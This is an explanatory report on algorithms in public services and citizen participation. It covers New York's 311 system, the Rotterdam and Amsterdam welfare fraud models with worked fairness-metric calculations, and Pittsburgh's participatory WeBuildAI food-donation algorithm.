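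Since September 2025, the Department of Environmental Protection has used a system called FloodVision to detect flooding and estimate its depth from the city's road cameras, without waiting for reports. Differences in who calls 311 therefore don't affect which floods it detects, though it can only find floods where there are cameras.

Automatic inspection can also miss what residents care about. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard University publication on city government, compared street scans with 14 years of 311 data from another city. The scans found defects whether or not anyone had complained, but they came from single passes along the street and, unlike complaints, contained no information about which defects bothered people.

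### AI in the 311 app

New York is also using AI to change how residents report problems. In March 2025 the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, told the City Council that AI chat assistants would save people from entering the same information repeatedly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Upcoming AI enhancements for 311 system* (2025). City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reported that the 311 app gained a tool in 2025 that tries to match a resident's photograph to a type of request.

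The app now also has an AI search. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes typing "sewer backup" after a foul smell woke everyone in his building, but the search did not find the right answer. One failed search does not show how well the tool works in general, but the city has a poor record with a similar product. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot on MyCity, a separate website for city services, appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The city has since abandoned the chatbot.

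Easier reporting could widen the gap between districts if the people who already report most are the first to use the new tools, or it could narrow the gap by helping people who found the old forms difficult. For problems such as fallen trees, the city could find out which happens by comparing the rate of repeat reports in each district before and after a change to the app.

### Supplying data and deciding how to use it

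Residents supply the data in 311, but officials decide what counts as a request and what happens to it. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, recounts applying for a New York identity card and calling 311 with a question about it. The staff were helpful and found a Mandarin interpreter, but they could not open a case because 311 had no category for the card. Correcting for under-reporting would not reveal problems like this, because residents cannot file them as requests.

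Officials also decide which problems are urgent. In the parks data, the typical wait for an inspection was about two days for a hazard and 18 days for roots affecting a sewer or pavement. That order seems sensible if the main danger is a falling branch, but someone who uses a wheelchair might give a broken pavement higher priority. Reporting it repeatedly would not change how the department ranks that type of problem. Liu and Garg also consulted parks staff when setting the weights in their simulations.

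Access to data on service requests does not give residents a vote on city agencies' priorities. BetaNYC's *BoardStat 2.0 (prototype)*, an unofficial website, shows what residents of each district report and how long the city takes to close each type of request. Residents could use these figures to put pressure on an agency, but the agency could ignore them. A City Council bill introduced in April 2026 would require 311 to tell people when an agency cannot act on their request, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 852* (2026), but it would not give them a vote on the agency's priorities.

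Tang recommends that the city ask residents more open questions. Taiwan's government used Polis during a dispute over ride-sharing. Polis is an online tool in which people agree or disagree with one another's statements but cannot reply to them. Statements that won support from otherwise opposed groups became proposals for further discussion and then regulation. New Yorkers could use a similar tool to debate which repairs should come first. This would give them more influence over the agenda than a 311 request does, though officials would still decide unless the city agreed to be bound by the result.

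Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found that voter turnout also tended to be lower in the districts they expected to report slowly, given residents' income, race and education. An open invitation to set the city's priorities might therefore attract mostly people from districts that already report quickly. In the summer of 2025, the technology office presented its list of algorithmic tools at four public libraries in Queens, where 10 to 30 people came to each session. In response to their comments, it began asking agencies how much autonomy each tool has and how often they use it, which changed what the city discloses. Residents were not choosing which tools the city should use.

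## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

New York's technology office asked library visitors about tools that city agencies were already using, but Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about a fraud model before using it on anyone. The council told the city to stop, but the city made some of the changes the council wanted and then tested the model on real applicants.

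Amsterdam began designing its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. Its builders hoped to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch systems, such as the one Rotterdam was using at the time.

### Rotterdam's ranked list

Rotterdam's model ranked about 30,000 people who were already on welfare, and the city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom where Braun and colleagues published their analysis, spent nearly two years obtaining the model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the code behind the charts contained the training records, without names, of 12,707 people the city had investigated.

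The reporters could then change a fact about everyone in the data and run the model again. It flagged people about 2.2 times as often when they all spoke poor Dutch as when they all spoke good Dutch, and more than five times as often when they were all migrant mothers as when they were all single Dutch men.

Age had the largest effect on the model's scores, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, the model did not process age, but the city's own evaluation ranked age as the most important input. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the model also recorded any general comment by a caseworker as a 1 and a blank as a 0, so praise and criticism had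 the same effect on a score.

Rotterdam's evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of a random sample had broken a rule, sometimes through an honest mistake. At that rate, the model might have found about 32 breaches in every 100 investigations, and the other 68 people would have been investigated despite breaking no rules. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) mentions Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, whose health suffered under repeated investigations although she had done nothing wrong.

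The city had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but it never ran that code. Its director of income said the city had run similar tests, which showed that some groups were over-represented. The city removed some proxies but kept using the model until late 2021. It then tried to develop a better one but gave up because it could not rule out discrimination.

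Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could show which groups the model flagged most, but not whether those groups had broken more rules or how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. Amsterdam later gave the reporters this information for Smart Check.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

A national scandal had made Dutch officials cautious. The government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021. Until 2007, Amsterdam sent investigators to the home of every welfare applicant, and it once used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

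Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city now handles welfare applications. A caseworker reads each one and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

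Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first reading, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It expected to save up to €2.4 million a year and to keep as many as 125 residents out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city also left out postcodes as a possible proxy. Rotterdam's model had combined 500 decision trees, which made it hard to tell how any one fact affected a score. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates each input's contribution and adds the contributions together, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets had raised or lowered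 the score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

This kind of explanation shows how the model reached a score, but the score could still be wrong. The training data, drawn from about 3,400 past investigations, gave some reason to expect errors. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

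That difference matters because a model learns how common problems are as well as what they look like. Suppose a combination of facts is twice as common among applications that merit investigation as among the rest. If half of all applications merit investigation, an application with that combination has a 67% chance of meriting it. If only 7% do, the chance is about 13%. A model trained on evenly split data would give the application a score of about 0.67 in both cases and flag it.

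The label was also partly a matter of opinion, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect migrants, the model could have learned the same bias.

### What the Participation Council could change

In the autumn of 2021, the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on work and welfare. The council had up to 15 members, including people on benefits and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site run by the city, the presentation covered the model's purpose, data and bias analysis in depth, and was followed by questions and discussion. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the 1970s, told reporters that members wanted to know whether the model was "to my advantage or disadvantage". They were still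 not convinced after two more meetings.

The members considered some of the inputs discriminatory, particularly year of birth. In response, the team removed age from the model and reduced the number of inputs. These were substantial changes, given how heavily Rotterdam's model relied on age.

In March 2022 the council nevertheless called on the city to stop the project, writing that it affected "the fundamental rights of citizens". Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so its members thought it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way. They also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

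The 3% figure roughly fits the city's numbers. If caseworkers flag seven people in 100 and more than half of the investigations find nothing, about three investigations find something. But caseworkers already read every application, so the city would look at the other 97 people's details with or without a model. A more accurate model could have spared some of those 97 an investigation. The council's argument about proportion therefore depended partly on whether Smart Check would be more accurate than caseworkers, which nobody yet knew.

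The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Unlike these advisers, members of the council might be investigated themselves. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support Smart Check as a whole.

On Arnstein's ladder, the council's role was placation, since it could get an input removed but could not stop the project.

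Elected politicians also had little influence at this stage. City council members first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" and had no vote on the system.

### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

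Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters the applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its own tests to the city. Officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with internal reports.

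The table gives the original model's results per 1,000 Dutch and per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. A "sound" application is one that did not merit investigation. The numbers of sound applications are calculated from the error rates that Lighthouse Reports published.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applications | 530 | 403 |
| Applications that merited investigation | 470 | 597 |
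| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |

Far more applications merited investigation in these data than in everyday practice, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two groups than for estimating how many people the city would flag in a normal month.

At least four measures can be used to compare the groups, and the model is fair by a given measure if both groups have the same result. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the model flags. The false positive share is the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate is the proportion of people with sound applications whom the model flags, so it measures the risk of being flagged for someone who has done nothing wrong. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged people whose applications turn out to be sound.

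| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but flagged Dutch applicants were more often innocent. A larger share of non-Dutch applications merited investigation, so the model was right more often when it flagged one, even though it wrongly flagged a much larger share of sound non-Dutch applications than of sound Dutch ones.

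Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. But even if the city had fully equalised the false positive share, with 137 people per 1,000 wrongly flagged in each group, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 34% for a non-Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications were sound. People who have done nothing wrong would probably care more about this chance than about their group's total.

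### Why the measures conflict

The same arithmetic shows why no model could have satisfied all four measures. Let w be the false positive share and r the false positive rate. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group whose applications merit investigation. Since only sound applications can be wrongly flagged:

w = r × (1 − p)

Here 1 − p is 0.530 for Dutch applicants and 0.403 for non-Dutch applicants. r and w can both be the same for the two groups only if their base rates are equal or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

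The other three measures can all be equal. If the model flagged 346 of every 1,000 people in each group, 137 of them wrongly, only the false positive rate would differ between groups.

A second conflict is between equal error rates and flags that are equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the model flagged 30% of the sound applications in each group and 60% of those that merited investigation. Both error rates would then be the same for the two groups. But the model would flag 159 Dutch applicants wrongly and 282 rightly, so 36% of the flagged Dutch applicants would have been flagged wrongly. For non-Dutch applicants the numbers would be 121 and 358, or 25%. This is close to the conflict that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved unavoidable for risk scores, and that made the Florida court score so hard to judge.

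The theorem rules out equality on every measure, but an unfair model can still improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole and writes that less bias on one definition always means more on another.

Suppose better information about Dutch applicants let the model flag the same 346 per 1,000, but only 121 of them wrongly. Suppose it also flagged 400 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 instead of 530, 128 of them wrongly. The difference in the numbers flagged would fall from 184 to 54, and the difference in the numbers wrongly flagged from 40 to 7. The gap in the false positive rate would shrink from 18 percentage points to 9, and the gap in the false discovery rate from 6 to 3. But the model would miss 81 more non-Dutch applications per 1,000 that merited investigation.

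All of these calculations take the base rates as given, which Benjamin's criticism of crime data gives reason to question. The base rates depend on staff's judgements about which applications merited investigation. Suppose 470 of every 1,000 applications in both groups truly merited it, and staff wrongly labelled another 127 non-Dutch applications as meriting it. If the model flagged those as often as the others with that label, about 75 more of its non-Dutch flags would be wrong. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise to 48%, and they would fare worse on all four measures. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the city's figures cannot rule it out.

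### Reweighting the past

The team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct its bias. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Among the cases labeled "investigation worthy", they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases.

Suppose the training data contain 100 cases from each group, and staff labelled 50 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. If each of the 50 counts as 1.1 cases and each of the other Western cases as 0.9, the weighted totals are 55 worth investigating and 45 not. Counting each of the 60 as about 0.92 and each of the other non-Western cases as 1.125 gives the same totals. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so inputs that act as proxies for nationality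 help the model's predictions less. The team needed data on applicants' nationality to set the weights, although nationality was never an input to the model.

Reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

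The difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, and the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting increased this difference. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

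Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that a model with less bias against migrants overall could still be biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Costanza-Chock gives a similar warning about auditing one trait at a time. De Zwart's more basic objection, which reweighting could not address, was that the city should not use people's past data to judge behaviour that it could not predict.

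### The bias changes direction

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports says it started in June, and officials had planned to start it in March. April is the most reliable start date because it also appears in *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the pilot in the Algorithm Register.

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee checked whether the application merited investigation. If so, a second employee investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff could also send unflagged applications for investigation.

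This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and that investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. Benjamin asks whether a tool shrinks or extends a system of punishment, and the pilot clearly extended it, although the city had designed Smart Check to do the opposite.

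The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' account of the model's performance is better supported because they published the totals behind it. Neither the city nor the reporters had an ideal comparison, because the model had replaced the old screening, so nobody could see which of the same applications caseworkers would have flagged.

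The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often, that would mean 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the men, the numbers would be 195 and 160, and chance would be a less likely explanation. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. That was a reasonable conclusion from a pilot of this size, but it meant the city could not meet its own condition for using the model.

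Lighthouse Reports suggests that investigations probably rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold fairly easily.

Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The team had adjusted the model to fit one group of past applicants, and the new applicants may have differed from them. Employees' judgements may also have changed. An application counted as wrongly flagged only if an employee decided it was sound, so if employees became stricter with one group, the model would seem to make fewer mistakes about that group.

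### Back to the caseworkers

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. In April 2024 the city council agreed not to extend the pilot or develop the model further.

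The Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project 20 months before the alderman, Groot Wassink, did so. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with "a crucial role" in the project's development and notes that the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns. The first claim is fair with respect to the inputs. But Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and better results might well have led to a longer pilot over the Participation Council's objections. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

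The critics did not think a better model would have solved the problem. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but they might lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from investigators.

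Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the need to document every change that might affect a claim. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how the city could have hired people to talk to residents in person instead.

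Some of the staff reached a different conclusion. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. The city had tested its caseworkers for comparison and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

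The surprising result for nationality does not prove that caseworkers favoured migrants. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the caseworkers' flags in that group would have counted as wrong. But Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make caseworkers fairer. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias.

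The pilot's results partly answer Chen. The model was no more accurate than caseworkers and might be just as biased, so it offered applicants little in return for the risks of a new system. Van der Vliet also acknowledged discrimination in the existing process, telling reporters who asked about it that her group had "always said" it was there.

Still, the staff's objection has merit, because the city had examined the model's errors far more closely than it usually examines its employees' errors, much as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues would expect. The mayor and aldermen had made a similar point in October 2023, just before the city dropped Smart Check. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office, they agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

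Complaints are a poor way to detect discrimination. A 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, reports 301 complaints in three years about how staff had treated people. Only four complaints registered since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description, but the city did not sort the complaints any further. Someone under investigation also cannot see whom the caseworker decided not to flag, so discrimination could easily go unreported.

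In the same letter, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether, because everyone has it. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks provide evidence about people nobody had suspected, and Rotterdam's figure of 21% came from a random sample. If Amsterdam's random checks found problems equally often among men and women, for instance, but caseworkers sent many more women to investigators, the city would have good reason to suspect bias. Investigators would still have to judge each case, so their own bias could affect the results. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

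Neither city appears to have replaced its model. Bodaar said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and the city's register entry, updated that September, lists Smart Check as out of use. In Rotterdam, the governing parties have pledged not to use algorithms that base decisions, even indirectly, on data that can be traced to people's origin. Taken literally, the pledge would exclude many inputs, since language, address and income can all be related to origin.

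Rotterdam also set up an advisory board on algorithms in 2022. In April 2023, the board discussed the welfare department's checks for bias, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024). Like Amsterdam's Participation Council, the board gives non-binding advice, but its members are academics and it has no seats for people on welfare.

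## An algorithm for food donations in Pittsburgh

The advisers in Rotterdam and Amsterdam could comment on a model, but officials chose its goal. In Pittsburgh, researchers let people with a stake in an algorithm decide how it should balance competing goals. The algorithm was for a charity, 412 Food Rescue, rather than the city government, but it had the familiar task of sharing out a limited supply among many claimants.

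When a shop or caterer in Pittsburgh has food it cannot sell, it can call a charity that passes the food on. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and often chose a recipient for convenience. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly.

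Donors are often in wealthier districts. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but may favour people who need it less. Sending it to poorer districts can mean longer drives and make drivers harder to find. Data can't determine how many extra minutes of driving are justified to serve a poorer district, so the researchers asked the people involved.

### Who took part

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers took volunteers roughly in the order they replied, up to a limit for each group. There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were employees, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteer drivers and six worked for donors. All were white except one, who was Asian, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The sessions took place over a year, and participants received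 $10 an hour.

None of the participants was included as someone who eats the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat it seldom know how it reaches them, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. A pantry manager probably knows a lot about her clients' needs, but she also has an interest in her own pantry getting more food.

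### Learning one person's judgment

The researchers described each choice using eight features: travel time, the number of clients an organisation serves, the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood, the weeks since its last donation, its donations over the past three months, and whether the food is a common type. They took these from their earlier research with the charity's donors, volunteers and recipients, published with the charity's co-founder Leah Lizarondo as *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They kept the features that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

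In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary recipients. One might be ten minutes away, in a district with 10% poverty, and have received food last week. The other might be 35 minutes away, in a district with 40% poverty, and have received nothing for three months. The participant chose which should get the donation, and software then looked for the weights that best explained all of that person's answers:

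value of recipient x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

chance of choosing x over y = Φ(value of x − value of y)

Here x₁ to x₈ are the features, scaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight the person seems to give a feature. People do not always answer consistently, so the model uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, to turn a difference in value into a probability. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, and the other features are equal. A recipient with 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time has a value of 1.0, and one with 0.3 and 0.1 has a value of 0.5. The difference is 0.5, which gives a probability of about 69% that she chooses the poorer, more distant recipient.

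Participants could correct the model learned from their answers. In a second session, they wrote their own rules, giving points for each feature, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model. In a third session, the researchers showed them graphs of the learned model and the written rules, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their written rules. For the 14 people with full results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their answers to new questions, and the written rules matched 78%. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56%, when guessing would match about 50%.

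The two methods could also bring out different opinions in the same person. One employee favoured poor districts when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. She kept the model based on pairs because she considered travel time and the last donation more important in practice.

Eight participants left before the third session, but the final algorithm included all 23 models. About a third of the models therefore represented people who had no chance to choose between two versions.

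### How the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three organisations, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose three models vote as follows:

| Model's ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
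| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

B wins because no model ranks it last. If the software counted only first places, all three would tie. The method is the same with hundreds of organisations, where first place earns one point fewer than the number of organisations.

Borda also tolerates some errors in the models. Procaccia (2026), one of the WeBuildAI researchers, explains in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* that if people's true rankings put one option well ahead of another, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse the order. Errors are more likely to change the result when options are close, so the charity's prototype showed a dispatcher the top 12 organisations, with their scores and the average ranking from each group, and left the final choice to the dispatcher.

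The result also depends on how many votes each model has. If the first model in the table had three votes and the others one each, A would win with 7 points to B's 6. The participants set these weights. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last. The participants reasoned that the staff understood the whole operation, while donors had little to do with the food once it left the building.

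Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each employee had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation had three. If staff and donors preferred one organisation, and recipients and volunteers preferred another, the first would win by 57 votes to 43, although only nine of the 23 participants supported it. The participants had agreed to this imbalance, but the people who would eat the food had no say in it.

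### A test on past donations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018 and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
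| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' districts | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations to 100 if one received them all. Choosing at random gave 32, so the algorithm spread food less evenly, but it sent more to poor districts. The trips were also slightly shorter. This suggests that the dispatchers' uneven pattern came largely from habit, and that the charity could be fairer without asking volunteers to drive further.

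The test probably overstates the algorithm's performance. The software excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it otherwise assumed that its first choice would accept. Dispatchers had to find someone who answered the phone and had room in the fridge that day. Some of the organisations they seemed to neglect may have turned food down.

The comparison also can't show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers did not test an algorithm they had designed alone. Another food project suggests that such an algorithm might have done well too. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes software for an Indiana charity that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI, but here the researchers chose the rule themselves. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's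 starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food relative to the people it serves. In simulations for Indiana, this spread food almost evenly, and drivers travelled 12% further on average than on their best route. The charity began using the software in April 2024.

Fairer distribution therefore does not require a vote. The better argument for WeBuildAI is that someone has to choose between fairness and distance, and people may accept the choice more readily if they helped make it.

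### What participants said about trust

The interviews give some support to that argument. All the participants who discussed it said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more because several groups had been included and because the charity was concerned about fairness. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight people became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they now knew how hard the decisions were.

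Openness also gave one volunteer, a woman in her twenties, a reason to trust the charity less. When she saw the average models, she noticed that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had contributed, but she concluded that the staff's principles differed from hers.

The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short trips, but they learned that some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from people who complained. The models also showed that employees disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. These findings could have been useful even if the charity had never run the algorithm.

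The interviews are limited evidence about trust, though. The researchers who asked the questions had also built the system, and one donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust them. The study had no comparison group that received a good explanation but no vote. Nobody had yet lost a donation because of the algorithm, which would have been a harder test of trust.

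### An easy case for participation

Few city systems would be as easy to design in this way. Donors, drivers, pantries and staff all wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each feature. A mistake also did fairly little harm. An organisation that missed a donation could move up the next ranking because it had waited longer, which is the opposite of the feedback loop in predictive policing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the method would work among people with polarised opinions.

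Participants also could not add features to the model, although they could give an existing one no weight. The researchers had excluded addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it was also a decision about fairness that the participants did not make. None of the eight features could show that a shelter was unusually full because of rain, an example Ridge gives in *People over algorithms* of local knowledge that software lacks.

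Participants could vote on how the algorithm should work but not on whether to build it, because the charity had already decided that it wanted one. This matters little when hardly anyone objects, but it would have mattered a great deal in Amsterdam. If the city had used this method for Smart Check, members of the Participation Council would have repeatedly chosen which of two welfare applicants the city should investigate. They thought the city should stop, but they could not have said so by choosing either applicant. Costanza-Chock's standard of community control would require giving them a way to say it.

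### What the charity kept

By 2019 the researchers had built a working prototype and planned to try it in the field. Lee, the lead author, now says on her homepage that the algorithm "is adopted by Food Rescue Hero", the charity's software platform, which food rescue groups elsewhere also use. The platform's account suggests that it adopted only part of the work.

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* says research with Lee led to Suggested Nonprofits, a tool released in 2024. When a dispatcher enters a donation, the tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food. It then ranks the rest, favouring those that are nearby or have not received food for a while. The account does not mention individual models, votes or weights for different groups.

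The tool also leaves out data on food insecurity because such data do not cover every area where the platform operates, which is a reasonable explanation for a national product. Still, the ranking in use is closer to the staff's average model than to any other group's. In the Pittsburgh study, staff gave the most weight to distance and time since the last donation, while the other groups gave more equal weight to poverty, income and access to food.

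The tool may still have helped. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports that sites in the lowest quarter for donations now receive twice as many as before it was introduced. Some of those sites might have recovered anyway, as patients in the Camden health trial did, and doubling can also mean going from one donation to two. But one would expect an increase from a ranking that favours organisations with long waits, and Food Rescue Hero (2024) noticed a similar change within a few months of the tool's release.

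412 Food Rescue has since adopted another AI tool, with a narrower form of participation. *RescueLens* (2026), by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes a language model that has sorted volunteers' comments since May 2025 and suggests which donors and recipients staff should contact about problems. The researchers interviewed three of the charity's organisers to find out what the tool should do. Volunteers supply the comments, much as New Yorkers supply 311 requests, but do not set the priorities.

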